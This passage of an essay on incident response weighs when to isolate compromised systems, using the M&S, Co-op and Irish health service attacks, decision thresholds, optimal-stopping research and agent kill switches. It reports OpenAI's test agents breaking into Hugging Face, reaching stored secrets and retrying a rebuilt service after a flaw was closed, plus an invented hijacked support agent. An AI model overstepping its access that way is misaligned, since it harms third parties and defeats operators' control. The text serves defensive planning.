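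The M&S figures don't separate losses caused by the attack from losses caused by the defence. Norman said that the company lost about £10 million in profit for each week without online trading. Less than twelve weeks passed between the discovery and the hearing, so the closed online shop can explain at most £115 million or so of the £300 million. The rest came from things like empty shelves, waste and unsold seasonal clothes, which either the attack or the defence could have caused. M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) shows a £210 million fall in adjusted profit before tax, which would have been £310 million without a £100 million insurance payment. The company listed another £131 million of incident costs separately. Those results also reflect everything else that affected M&S that year, including strong growth in food sales.

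Quick action and a segmented network surely helped Co-op, but the two cases can't prove that they saved it some £200 million. M&S sells a third of its clothing and homeware online, so it had far more to lose from a closed website than a chain of convenience stores did. The intruders had two days inside M&S before anyone noticed, and they may have been better prepared there. Nobody knows what either attack would have cost if the companies hadn't disconnected their systems. The witnesses were also defending their own decisions, and Norman told MPs that Co-op had probably closed its systems "more radically than we did", which is hard to reconcile with closing a single zone.

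### Ireland's national shutdown

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services and has over 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations. In 2021 its network was flat. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March, and the intruder set off ransomware at about 01:00 on 14 May. Hospitals began reporting failed systems at 02:50. On a call at 05:10, technical staff decided to cut all the network's internal and external connections, and by 10:00 the HSE was switching off all its systems.

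That removed everyone's access, including the intruder's. Doctors lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and scans. Email and networked phones stopped too, so staff organised the response by mobile phone, fax and meetings in person. More than half the country's hospitals cancelled at least some outpatient appointments. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and the HSE had to arrange urgent treatment in private hospitals. A week after the shutdown, the State Claims Agency had to confirm that its indemnity scheme covered doctors, nurses and midwives making decisions without their usual systems.

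HSE managers told PwC that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of the environment. Most of the affected systems would therefore have been unusable even without the shutdown, and the ransomware might have encrypted more. The encryption also caused more of the weeks-long delay than the disconnection did. A month after the attack, the HSE had decrypted only 47% of its servers, even though the attackers had released a working decryption tool within a week.

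Organisations on the edge of the network, by contrast, can suffer more from the isolation than from the attack itself. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report from Ireland's state auditor, groups the independently run public hospitals by how badly they were affected. In the moderately affected group, local systems generally still worked, and the main problems arose because the HSE had cut off access to national systems. X-ray machines worked, for example, but staff couldn't see a patient's earlier scans or send new ones to another hospital.

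The Department of Health had a similar case on a smaller scale. Its monitoring company raised the alarm on 13 May, and new security software prevented most of the damage. The department still shut down some services and its email on 14 May to contain and assess the attack. Email returned on 20 May, but the department went a month without a set of shared government services. It was reconnected to them on 14 June, after it had met the requirements of the office that runs them.

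Spending is a poor measure of the harm done by isolating systems. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the HSE spent €37 million on running costs and €14 million on capital costs because of the attack in 2021, mainly on recovery, outside experts and new equipment. Nobody has counted the staff time, the independent hospitals' costs or the effect of delayed treatment. The auditor also found it hard to separate cancellations due to the attack from those due to Covid-19.

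Some security professionals see any shutdown on this scale as a disgrace. Rafal Los of the security company ExtraHop told Computer Weekly that he would fire a security chief who had to shut down the business. That seems too harsh on the person making the decision at 05:10, who faced ransomware spreading across a flat network and could not tell clean systems from infected ones. But Los is right that the failure happened earlier. PwC found that several detections of the intruder before 14 May were not properly investigated, and that responders had no prepared list of which clinical systems to restore first.

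### Warning an intruder who has other ways in

Isolating a compromised system alerts the intruder that someone has noticed. This doesn't matter if isolation removes all of the intruder's access, but early in an investigation responders have usually found only some of it.

In 2020 the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly published *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*. Its list of common mistakes includes several measures that look like prompt containment. If responders block an intruder's internet addresses at once, the intruder can easily switch to new ones, and the responders lose sight of the traffic they were watching. If they reset a few passwords, the intruder can probably still get in with others or by creating new accounts. If they start repairing machines before collecting data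 from them, they lose evidence and may prompt the intruder to change methods.

CISA, one of the agencies behind the 2020 advice, also tells ransomware victims to isolate affected systems immediately, giving priority to those essential to daily operations. Both positions make sense, despite the apparent contradiction, because they deal with intruders at different stages. An intruder whose ransomware is already encrypting files is no longer hiding, so responders have no reason to hide what they know, and more files are lost every minute they wait. An intruder who has been quietly reading email for three months will probably do little more harm in the next few hours, and a partial cut could make that intruder disappear into parts of the network that nobody is watching. In that situation it is better to find the other ways in first and then close them all at the same time.

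The difficult case is an intruder who is still quiet but is preparing to use ransomware. Ireland faced this on 12 and 13 May 2021. One hospital noticed malicious activity, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall. The Department of Health installed its new security software the next day. Both defended themselves well. The HSE investigated the hospital's warning and wrongly concluded that the suspicious activity had come from the hospital, when it had come from the HSE. Hours later the intruder ran the ransomware across the HSE and six hospitals. The intruder may have hurried after meeting resistance, or may have planned to strike that night anyway. Either way, waiting to learn more did not help the HSE, because it was not using the time to find the intruder.

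Co-op's experience supports both kinds of advice. Its staff spent a weekend locking accounts one after another, and the following Thursday they discovered hostile software still running and several controllers compromised. The intruders had clearly kept some access after the first round of lockouts. But that round seems to have slowed them, and Co-op still had time to close the zone before any ransomware arrived.

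So delaying isolation is worthwhile only if the harm is slow, someone is watching the intruder and can disconnect everything within minutes if the harm speeds up, and the investigation has a deadline. A company that can't monitor its network overnight gains nothing by waiting until morning.

AI agents change this calculation somewhat. An agent that has been hijacked or has overstepped may not react to being noticed, but it will still react to a partial cut. OpenAI's agents, for example, kept trying the rebuilt package service after responders had closed the flaw the agents had been using. Watching an agent is also risky because it can do so much in an hour. When an agent is visibly doing harm, a complete cut avoids the problem of a partial one, and there is little reason to wait.

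A stolen credential is closer to the quiet intruder. If Larkfield learns that someone abroad has used its ticket token twice in a week, it can reasonably spend an hour checking whether the other four credentials have leaked too. Then it should cancel all five at the same time.

### Destroying evidence held in memory

Shutting down a machine erases its working memory, which can hold records of running programs, open connections and recent commands, and sometimes the keys that ransomware is using to encrypt files. Tim Rawlins of the security company NCC Group told Computer Weekly that responders should therefore pull "the network plug, not the power plug", and CISA gives the same advice.

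A restart does the same damage but looks more harmless. On 13 May 2021, the day before the ransomware ran, the HSE's security supplier emailed to say that at least 16 systems had shown unhandled threats since 7 May. According to PwC, the HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. Restarting a server clears its memory but doesn't remove malicious software that is set to start with the machine. The intruder had set up the first infected workstation this way in March.

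Lost evidence makes the isolation last longer. If responders can't establish which machines the intruder used, they have to treat every machine as suspect and check or rebuild it before reconnecting it. This delay appears only weeks later, when it is easy to blame on the attack rather than on the hasty isolation.

For an AI agent, the missing evidence may include the text it was working from, its plan, and the instructions it gave its helpers, so Larkfield's engineer pauses the containers instead of killing them. She should also check that her firewall rule still lets the server send its logs to Larkfield's log storage, or she will have no record of what the server does after the cut. Some of the evidence belongs to the model supplier and the email provider, so she needs to ask them to preserve it before its scheduled deletion.

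Saving evidence should not delay disconnection by much. Copying a large server's memory can take a long time, and an intruder with a live connection can keep working throughout. In most cases, disconnecting first and copying afterwards loses very little evidence. Rawlins also distinguishes compromised machines from those that responders merely want to protect. An orderly shutdown of a machine the intruder hasn't reached loses no evidence of the attack and keeps the intruder from attacking it, though a sudden loss of power may crash it.

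### Shai-Hulud and the order of steps

Disconnecting first is a bad idea if the malicious software does damage when it loses its connection. NIST's 2012 guidance on incident response gave the example of a program that regularly contacts another machine and overwrites the disk when it gets no reply. For years this risk was mostly theoretical.

In November 2025 a new version of a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the library that had carried the altered version of Cline's tool. It stole developers' credentials, posted them on the code-hosting site GitHub, and used them to infect more packages. Security researchers at GitLab, a competing code host, reported that the worm had a "dead man's switch" that would try to destroy the user's files if it could use neither GitHub nor npm, overwriting them so that nobody could recover them.

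The reports that the worm could destroy data are therefore correct, with two qualifications. GitLab based its warning on what the code would do, not on a count of wiped machines. And the trigger was the loss of two particular services, which could happen even if nobody isolated the machine. GitLab warned that if GitHub removed the worm's pages in bulk, or npm revoked the stolen tokens in bulk, thousands of infected machines might start deleting files at once.

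The safest order against such a worm is to stop the software, then cut the network, then revoke the credentials. On a rented server, the hosting company's console may be able to suspend the whole machine, which halts every program and keeps the memory. Larkfield's engineer planned to apply the firewall rule first and pause the containers second. Swapping the two steps would add perhaps ten seconds, enough time for the agent to take five actions. She would also need to suspend the whole server, because pausing only the containers would leave malicious software outside them running. Once the server is suspended and cut off, she can end the agents' database sessions.

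A laptop is harder to deal with, because its owner usually can't freeze it. If the owner has good reason to suspect this kind of worm, switching the laptop off at once will probably save the files but lose whatever was in memory. That reverses CISA's usual order, and it is only worth doing for malware known or strongly suspected to destroy data. With ordinary ransomware on 300 machines, nobody has time to freeze them one at a time, and cutting the network first is still better. Backups that the infected machine can't reach make the decision much less frightening.

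### When other work depends on the AI service

Disconnecting systems does the most harm when nobody can do the work any other way. Nick Folland, M&S's general counsel, advised other companies to make sure they can run their business on pen and paper. PwC found that the Irish health services best able to continue were arguably those that still used paper records. Co-op had paper procedures ready, but Kendal-Ward told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that much depends on how often a company tests them. Elsey doubts that paper is a sustainable answer and would prefer a separate set of basic systems, cut off from the main network, for the few processes a business can't do without.

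An AI service can become indispensable without anyone deciding that it should. Larkfield's plan assumes that staff can answer tickets by hand for a day. Suppose that after two years the support agent handles 400 tickets a day. Of the eight people who once did this work, the company has kept two, who deal with complaints. Each can answer about 50 tickets a day. If the engineer isolates the agents, 300 tickets go unanswered on the first day. The backlog reaches 900 after three days and 3,000 after a fortnight like Co-op's, which has ten working days.

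The two remaining employees may not manage even 50 each. They used to look up customers in the database, but for the past year they have asked the search helper instead, and the old search page no longer works. One of them joined after the agent was introduced and has never answered a technical ticket. A developer has also connected the booking software to the search helper, because it is good at spotting when two patient records belong to the same person. Nobody added this connection to the emergency plan. When the engineer presses the button to stop some odd emails, receptionists at dental practices can't register new patients.

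If a company has no fallback for an AI system, an operator who learns how much disruption she caused by isolating it too early will hesitate to press the button again. A real attack will then have longer to run.

Larkfield's fallback can do less than the agent does. Perhaps 40 of the 400 daily tickets are urgent, such as one from a practice that can't open its appointment book. Two people can handle those if they can find them, so a box on the support form marked "we can't see patients" would help more than a second AI system. The other tickets can get a prewritten automatic reply with an honest estimate of the delay. Staff need their own database accounts, which the button doesn't affect, and a search page that works without a model. The booking software needs a setting that skips the check for duplicate records and puts new patients on a list for someone to review later.

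All of this costs little, but it goes out of date quickly as people leave and software changes. Larkfield could switch the agents off for one morning a month and have the two employees handle the tickets themselves. The first attempt would probably go badly, and the company would learn that the booking software depends on the search helper.

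## How to decide when to isolate

Larkfield's engineer has to weigh the cost of acting against the cost of waiting while the alarm is still on her screen. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, D the loss she avoids by acting now if it is, and C the cost of isolating. If she isolates, the company pays C whether or not anything is wrong. If she doesn't, it can expect to lose p × D that it could have avoided. Isolating is therefore worthwhile when

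p × D > C

which means that p has to be greater than C/D. The figures below are invented.

| What she cuts off | Cost of isolating (C) | Loss avoided (D) | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The support agent | $40,000 | $2 million | 2% |
| The whole network | $3 million | $5 million | 60% |

Cutting off the agent causes late replies and some overtime, while closing the network stops appointments at every dental practice that uses the software. So she should cut off the agent even when the alarm is probably false.

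D covers only the loss she can still prevent. If the agent has already emailed out the whole customer list, that loss is no reason to isolate, however large it is.

The 60% figure compares closing the network with doing nothing. She could instead cut off only the agent. Closing the network as well would then avoid another $3 million at an extra cost of $2.96 million, which is worthwhile only if p is above 98.7%. The comparison changes if she finds signs that an intruder has moved beyond the agents' server, because cutting off the agent would then avoid much less than $2 million.

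The rule also sets the threshold for isolation a little too high. After a real compromise, Larkfield would probably have to take the system down at some point anyway, so C is arguably an extra loss only when the alarm is false. Counting it that way changes the threshold to C/(C + D), which lowers it from 60% to 37.5% for the network and makes almost no difference for the agent.

### How rare events weaken an alarm

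The engineer can't read p off the detector's specifications. Suppose that a session is one run of the agent, from opening a ticket to closing it, and that one session in 10,000 is compromised. The detector catches 99% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 0.2% of healthy ones, which sounds excellent. In 10,000 sessions it will on average flag 0.99 compromised sessions and 20 healthy ones, so the probability that a flagged session is really compromised is

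0.99 / (0.99 + 20) = 4.7%

That is enough to justify cutting off the agent, which costs $40,000 and avoids an expected loss of about $94,000 (4.7% of $2 million). It does not justify a network shutdown, which would cost $3 million and avoid an expected loss of about $236,000.

An alarm is more likely to be right when compromises are more common. If a wave of hostile tickets raised the rate to one compromised session in 100, an alarm would be right 83% of the time. News that similar companies are under attack is therefore a good reason to take alarms more seriously.

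If a second detector of the same quality independently flagged the session, the probability would rise from 4.7% to 96%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Two detectors that both react to email volume will both go off on a morning when 200 practices write in about a software fault.

The rule has a weakness here because it treats each alarm separately, although each further false alarm does more harm than the last. At 400 tickets a day, Larkfield handles 10,000 sessions in 25 days, during which the detector would raise about 21 flags, roughly 20 of them false. Isolating the agent every time would cost about $840,000 and avoid a loss of about $2 million, so isolation is still justified under the rule. But customers would not put up with losing support almost every day, and staff would soon stop believing the alarms.

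A cheaper first step would be to hold only the flagged session and have a person answer that ticket, which costs a few dollars. This wouldn't stop a thief who already had the credentials, but it would give the engineer time to investigate.

### Checking before acting

Looking takes time, and a real attacker can use that time. Let L be the extra loss that a real compromise would cause during the check. Checking first spares the company the cost of isolating a healthy system, which saves (1 − p) × C on average, and it costs p × L on average. If the check always gives the right answer, then checking first is better than isolating at once when

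p × L < (1 − p) × C

With p at 4.7% and C at $40,000, L can be as high as about $808,000. If the $2 million loss builds up evenly over an hour, the engineer has 24 minutes to investigate. If the agent could cause the whole loss with a single message, she has no time to investigate.

She can also cut off the agent at once and then investigate whether to close the network. Cutting off the agent reduces the harm an attacker can do during the investigation, so she can take longer over it. The exception is a quiet intruder who has other ways in and would notice the cut.

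*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) used a simulated chemical plant to measure how often it is better to investigate before acting. In the typical case, the readings from a group of sensors freeze. The cause is either a failed network link, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a frozen electronic module, which takes about an hour to replace. After the wrong repair, the plant keeps drifting towards an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and shows which of the two is at fault. The study simulated 1,990 faults and disturbances and tested every candidate action at each of 9,908 decision points.

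When Mohammadi Ruzbahani scored the actions with the true cause known, investigating was the best choice in only about 1% of decisions, as expected, since investigating can only waste time if the right repair is already known. When the scoring used what the operator knew at the time, with both causes still possible, investigating was best in 15.5% of the ambiguous decisions. In a harder set of cases where the plant had no backup channel, the figure was 33.1%.

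Reviews after an incident are open to the same bias. Once reviewers know that an alarm was real, 20 minutes of checking looks wasted, even if checking was the right decision. Still, in the other 84.5% of ambiguous decisions, a different action, such as a repair or a call for help, did at least as well. The faults were also accidental, and the scoring method assumes that nobody is forging the evidence, which an intruder might do.

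### Optimal stopping

So far the engineer has decided only once, but in a real incident she can decide again after each new alert. Mathematicians call the problem of choosing the best moment to act under uncertainty optimal stopping. A house seller faces it with every offer, because accepting rules out a better offer and refusing risks getting no other.

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, applied this theory to a company that serves customers through a public gateway. Every 30 seconds, their software counts severe alerts, minor alerts and login attempts, and uses the counts to update the probability that an intrusion is under way, which they call the belief. It then either waits or takes the next of three defensive actions, in that order: revoking user certificates, blocking suspicious internet addresses, and blocking the gateway for everyone.

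Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy is to act when the belief that an intrusion is under way passes a threshold, provided that more alerts reliably indicate an intrusion. Each later action requires at least as high a belief as the one before it, so the broadest isolation requires the strongest evidence.

Their scoring shows how this relates to the simple rule. In the version with a single defensive action, the defender earns 1 point for every 30 seconds of service, loses 10 for every 30 seconds of intrusion, and gains 12.5 for stopping a real one. If the defender had to choose between stopping now and continuing for one more step, with nothing to follow, stopping would be better when

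belief × 22.5 > 1

or above a belief of 4.4%. This is p × D > C again, with a D of 22.5 and a C of 1. The best threshold is higher than 4.4%, because a defender who continues can still stop 30 seconds later with more evidence. The gap between the two thresholds reflects the value of waiting.

Tests of the method ran real software and real attacks on an emulated company network with 31 components. The learned policies stopped nearly all the intrusions and did much better than a policy of acting on every alert. Quieter attackers were harder to tell from normal traffic, so the learned policies more often acted before the attack had started.

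Two test conditions favored the defender. The attackers followed a fixed script regardless of what the defender did. Intrusions also had a 1% chance of starting in each 30-second step, so one began after 50 minutes on average. Most companies go far longer between serious intrusions, and when intrusions are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false.

### Newer tests

Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with systems that change. The test system ran eight copies of a service, and the software could rebuild any copy that appeared compromised. Partway through, the researchers started background programs that altered the normal pattern of alerts. The software adjusted in 19 seconds, while a widely used learning method needed more than 30 minutes on the same hardware. The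 software can adjust this fast only if someone gives it an accurate model of the changed system, and it still assumes an attacker with a fixed strategy.

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, tested defenses on an emulated industrial control network that runs two water tanks. The defender sees only counts of network traffic and can reset one computer, one tank's controls or everything. They ran 20 episodes against each of three attackers: one that headed straight for the tanks, one that explored first, and one that avoided recently reset machines. Their best method, which estimates how far the attacker has got, did nearly as well as a defender that could see every move, and clearly better than one that reacted to the latest traffic counts. The model assumes that every reset takes effect instantly, and it doesn't yet account for whether a reset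 is safe for the plant.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a red button. The defender could only shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The network had 37 virtual machines and an automated attacker that worked for two hours. Half of the set-ups also included simulated employees who sent emails and opened files. The researchers ran 134 episodes and also gave the task to five people with experience of reading security logs.

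Each defender received penalties for the machines the attacker took over and for the machines the defender isolated. The table shows the average total penalty when the simulated employees were at work; lower is better.

| Defender | Attacker heading for the payroll server | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert about a machine | 9,525 | 12,157 |
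| Trained software | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained software that saw false alarms in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The software trained without false alarms stopped the attacker best but had the highest total cost, because it isolated so many healthy machines. Adding a 1% rate of false and missed alerts to its training roughly halved the cost in one column and reduced it by 40% in the other. People let the attacker get a little further but isolated far fewer machines unnecessarily.

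Doing nothing worked as well as any other option against the attacker heading for the payroll server, because that attacker took over few valuable machines and the scoring penalized downtime heavily. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that attacks would have to do about 30% more harm before any of the software was worth using against this attacker.

These results are a strong warning about false alarms, but they probably exaggerate people's advantage. Only five people took part, and they presumably knew that an attack was under way. The defenders also had no command to undo an isolation, so a machine isolated by mistake stayed isolated until the two hours were over. Software that could release a healthy machine after ten minutes would have done better.

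All these programs choose from a short list of actions. Other researchers use language models to write the response plan itself. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) have a model propose actions and then check each one against the system's constraints and the action's predicted results. An operator can make the check stricter to reduce the risk of invented or useless steps. An earlier method, described in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), produced plans with recovery times up to 22% shorter than those of the leading general models of the time. That test used logs from published incidents, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a live one.

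### Unknown losses and adaptive opponents

Nobody at Larkfield knows what D is. Even a year later, M&S couldn't separate the cost of the attack on it from the cost of its defence, so an engineer can't be expected to do so in advance. If D for a hijacked agent could be anywhere from $200,000 to $20 million, the threshold for isolating it could be anywhere from 20% down to 0.2%.

It is often easier to calculate how large the damage from a compromise, D, would have to be to justify isolation. If an alarm is right 4.7% of the time and isolating the system costs $40,000, isolation is worthwhile when a real compromise would cost more than about $850,000. The engineer may not be able to estimate D, but she can probably judge whether an attacker with the customer database could do that much damage.

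D should also include harm to outsiders, which is easy to leave out and may never appear in the company's accounts. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on a company that had no part in the decision to let them run. Averages can also mislead. A company that would not survive a $5 million loss should act on weaker evidence than the rule suggests, because many small savings can't make up for one disaster.

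An attacker who adapts is a more basic problem. One who knows roughly where the threshold is can work slowly enough to stay under it, or trigger false alarms until staff raise it. The 4.7% calculation assumes that compromised sessions will keep looking as they did in the detector's evaluation, but attackers have a strong incentive to make them look different.

Researchers have responded by modelling the attacker as a second player. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) extends the stopping method to an attacker who changes strategy in response to the defender. Hammar's thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), also covers the case, surely the usual one, where players have an inaccurate picture of the system.

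Even these models need a list of what the attacker can do. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) examines what happens when the list grows. In its simulated network, the attacker has to learn how to use the new actions before the defender can train against it. Real defenders would be in the same position whenever attackers got a better AI model, and they would first have to notice the change.

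### How Microsoft Defender chooses what to isolate

Companies already let software isolate machines, despite these problems. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature combines alerts from devices, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and cuts them off. The actions Microsoft lists include disabling an account, blocking a suspicious account on protected devices only, and isolating a device.

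Whether to isolate a device depends on where the attacker is working. If the attacker is using a stolen account, suspending that account may be enough. If malicious code is already running on a laptop, suspending the account leaves the code in place, so Defender isolates the laptop.

Microsoft gives the example of QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. A user there opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker.

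| Time (UTC) | What happened | Seconds since the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | The code ran, and two separate detectors raised alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender selected isolation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure started | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The device was cut off | 128 |

Defender isolated the device because only one machine was involved, there was no sign that the attack had spread, and the code was already running. As at Larkfield, most of the delay came before isolation. Microsoft saw no malicious activity afterwards.

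This is a single success that Microsoft picked to promote its own product. The 128 seconds are also counted from the first serious alert. According to the timeline, someone opened the file at some point in the hour before that, so the attacker may have had much longer than two minutes. Even so, few human teams would have isolated the laptop that quickly.

Microsoft says that it maintains a "confidence level of 99% or higher" for these actions. It calls this figure precision, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 automatic actions hit a real attack. In the detector example, 99% is instead the share of compromised sessions that Larkfield's invented detector catches, and its precision is only 4.7%. If compromises were as rare as one in 10,000 and Defender caught 99% of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one healthy case in a million and still reach 99% precision.

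Microsoft bases the figure on real customer data, and its own experts help decide which detections were correct. New detectors first run in an audit mode and then reach customers gradually. The figure is plausible because Defender acts only when several signals agree, but it is an average, and a company with unusual software might see more mistakes. It also doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses, and Defender probably misses some because it waits for several signals to agree.

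At 99% precision, isolating a system is worthwhile in nearly every case where it would do more good than harm in a real attack. Microsoft limits the harm from the 1% of isolations that are mistaken by ending isolation automatically after a time and letting staff end it sooner. It supports automatic isolation only for workstations and labels the feature a preview in its documentation. The feature could therefore protect the laptops in Larkfield's office but not the server that runs the agents.

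Administrators can exempt accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses from automated responses. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, they can also choose fully automatic action, one of several levels that need a person's approval, or no automatic response for a group of devices. Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken protection.

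Its advice is reasonable for ordinary laptops. But the decision rule requires stronger evidence when isolating a system would be more disruptive, and these settings provide no way to set that requirement. For a machine that a whole warehouse depends on, requiring approval is a better compromise than a full exemption, as long as someone is available at any hour to give it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

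After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule based on a deadline rather than an estimated probability. The most serious alerts from its new monitors page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

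Under this rule, somebody has to justify letting a run continue, whereas the old practice required a case for stopping it. The rule suits research because pausing a test does little harm, so C is small and even a weak suspicion is enough to justify a pause. It would probably have stopped the agents on 19 July before they reached the 956 secrets.

It is less clear whether the rule would have paused the test on 27 June, when the responders knew that the alert was real but let the test continue. If "false alarm" means that nothing happened, the rule would have required them to pause it. If the term also covers alarming behaviour that a hacking test might be expected to produce, responders could make the same mistake again. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which may settle the question.

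Half an hour is also too long for some agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something, so a full hour could pass before a pause. Larkfield's support agent could take 1,800 actions in that time. Larkfield would need a shorter deadline, and detection and checking together could take at most the 24 minutes from the earlier example.

### Leaving the decision to software

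The main argument for automatic isolation is that it saves time. It would have prevented nearly all the actions Larkfield's agent took while the engineer and her manager were deciding what to do, and it works just as fast on a Sunday. A false alarm that annoyed the sales department also wouldn't make it slower to respond the next time.

The main argument against automatic isolation is that software can wrongly disconnect many systems very quickly. In the test by Nyberg and colleagues, acting on every alert was worse than doing nothing, whichever attacker the software faced. Software may also lack information that any employee would have, such as that this morning's flood of emails comes from a fault in the booking system. Attackers can exploit an automatic response too. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the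 SANS Institute that an attacker could, in certain conditions, use Microsoft's feature to disable all of a company's user accounts.

Microsoft's 99% is compatible with the poor results in the Swedish test because Defender can leave doubtful cases to the security team and act only on the clearest ones, while the software in the test had nobody to pass doubtful cases to. That suggests giving software the clear cases and people the rest, which works only if the software reliably alerts someone. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* points out that the same stopping rule can determine when to alert a human operator. The threshold for calling an engineer can be much lower than the threshold for disconnecting anything, because an unnecessary phone call does so little harm.

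The decision to isolate should depend on how much would be cut off as well as how strong the evidence is. Wrongly holding one session for ten minutes does almost no harm, so software can make that decision on weak evidence. It shouldn't close a hospital network on weak evidence, because the harm would be enormous, hard to predict and partly impossible to express in money.

It would be sensible for Larkfield to have software hold any flagged session and page the engineer. If a second, independent detector agreed, or if she hadn't ruled out a real problem within 15 minutes, the software would close the agents' segment. It should not be able to close the whole network. Even when two detectors agree and there is a 96% chance that the alarm is real, closing only the segment is better than closing the whole network, unless someone has found signs that the intruder has got out of the segment.

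## Who may order the isolation

When Larkfield's agent went wrong at 10:00, the engineer and her manager took ten minutes to decide whether to isolate it, and the agent performed 300 actions in that time. They spent part of the ten minutes judging the alarm and the rest reaching each other and getting permission, which Larkfield could have given months earlier.

Pre-authorisation is permission that a company gives before an incident for named people or software to isolate systems without asking again. It can be very short. Larkfield's might read: "The engineer on call may close the agents' segment, freeze the containers and revoke their credentials if she can't rule out a compromise. She tells her manager within 15 minutes of doing so." She still has to judge the evidence, but she no longer has to call her manager before isolating the systems.

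The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), drawing lessons from the attack on Hugging Face, advises companies to settle, before an agent starts work, who will decide whether to pause or terminate it. This is easy to neglect because several teams tend to share responsibility for an agent. At Larkfield, the support team uses the agent, the engineers built it, and whoever is on call monitors it. In an emergency, most people would ask the support manager, who has the strongest reason to refuse.

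Colonial Pipeline had something close to pre-authorisation in 2021. Its chief executive told the Senate that a control centre supervisor ordered the pipeline stopped after a colleague reported the ransom note. This was fast, but it also meant that one supervisor could halt a large share of the East Coast's fuel supply. Permission to isolate a system should therefore depend on how much else would stop working.

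### Small cuts alone, large cuts in pairs

Some products already divide the cuts by size. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A buyer could attach a different permission to each. Larkfield's version might look like this:

| Cut | Who may order it | Second person needed |
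|---|---|---|
| Hold one session | Software, or anyone in support | No |
| Close the agents' segment, freeze the agents, revoke their credentials | Engineer on call, or software if a second detector agrees or she hasn't cleared the alarm in 15 minutes | No |
| Close the whole network | Engineer on call | Yes, any one of three directors |

A two-person rule requires a second person to approve the isolation, to prevent an expensive mistake. Closing Larkfield's network by mistake would cost about $3 million. The approver should have different information from the person requesting the isolation. A director who knows that the booking software broke that morning could prevent the mistake, but a second engineer looking at the same screen probably couldn't.

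A five-minute wait for the directors allows a running agent another 150 actions. Larkfield can avoid most of these by letting the engineer close the agents' segment on her own authority before she rings the directors. The wait then helps only an intruder who has already got out of the segment.

The bigger danger is that nobody answers. Suppose that at night each director picks up within five minutes four times in five. If the rule names one director, the engineer gets no answer on 20% of nights. If any of the three will do and she rings them all at once, the chance that none picks up is

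0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

This assumes that the directors miss calls independently, which won't be true on a night when they are all at the company party. It also assumes that she has their mobile numbers stored outside the company's own systems. Larkfield still needs a rule for nights when no director answers. For example, if nobody answers within ten minutes and she has seen signs of an intruder outside the agents' segment, she may close the network on her own authority.

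### Nights and false alarms

Many of the incidents described so far began or reached a crisis outside office hours: the Irish health service's at one in the morning, M&S's at Easter, and OpenAI's and Hugging Face's at weekends. A company Larkfield's size can't staff a security desk all night, but it can pay one engineer at a time to be on call and let the software close the segment if she doesn't respond to the alarm.

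Permission could even be wider at night. Dental practices don't book patients at 3 a.m., so a network closure that ends before they open might cost Larkfield $200,000 instead of $3 million. With $5 million at stake, the probability needed to justify the closure falls from 60% to 4%. But someone has to be able to reopen the network by eight, and Colonial's restart took far longer than its shutdown.

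Staff also need protection when they isolate a healthy agent, because most isolations under a sensible rule will be false alarms. With Larkfield's detector, about 19 of every 20 agents that an engineer isolates under the rule will be healthy. A manager who judges her by whether the alarm was real will be punishing her for doing what the company asked.

The company should promise in writing that nobody will be disciplined for disconnecting a system in good faith within the limits, and any review should judge the decision by what the person knew at the time. The same protection should cover an engineer who reasonably decided to wait, but not someone who closes the network alone during working hours with directors nearby. How the manager behaves after the first false alarm will matter more than the document. People learn to wait when they hear remarks like Rafal Los's about firing security chiefs.

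In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test that later led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. OpenAI is right to separate the power to stop from the power to restart, because many people should be able to stop a test, but the person who approves a restart ought to know what went wrong. Its announcement doesn't name the roles that hold either power, so outsiders can't judge whether the new rules would have changed the decision in June.

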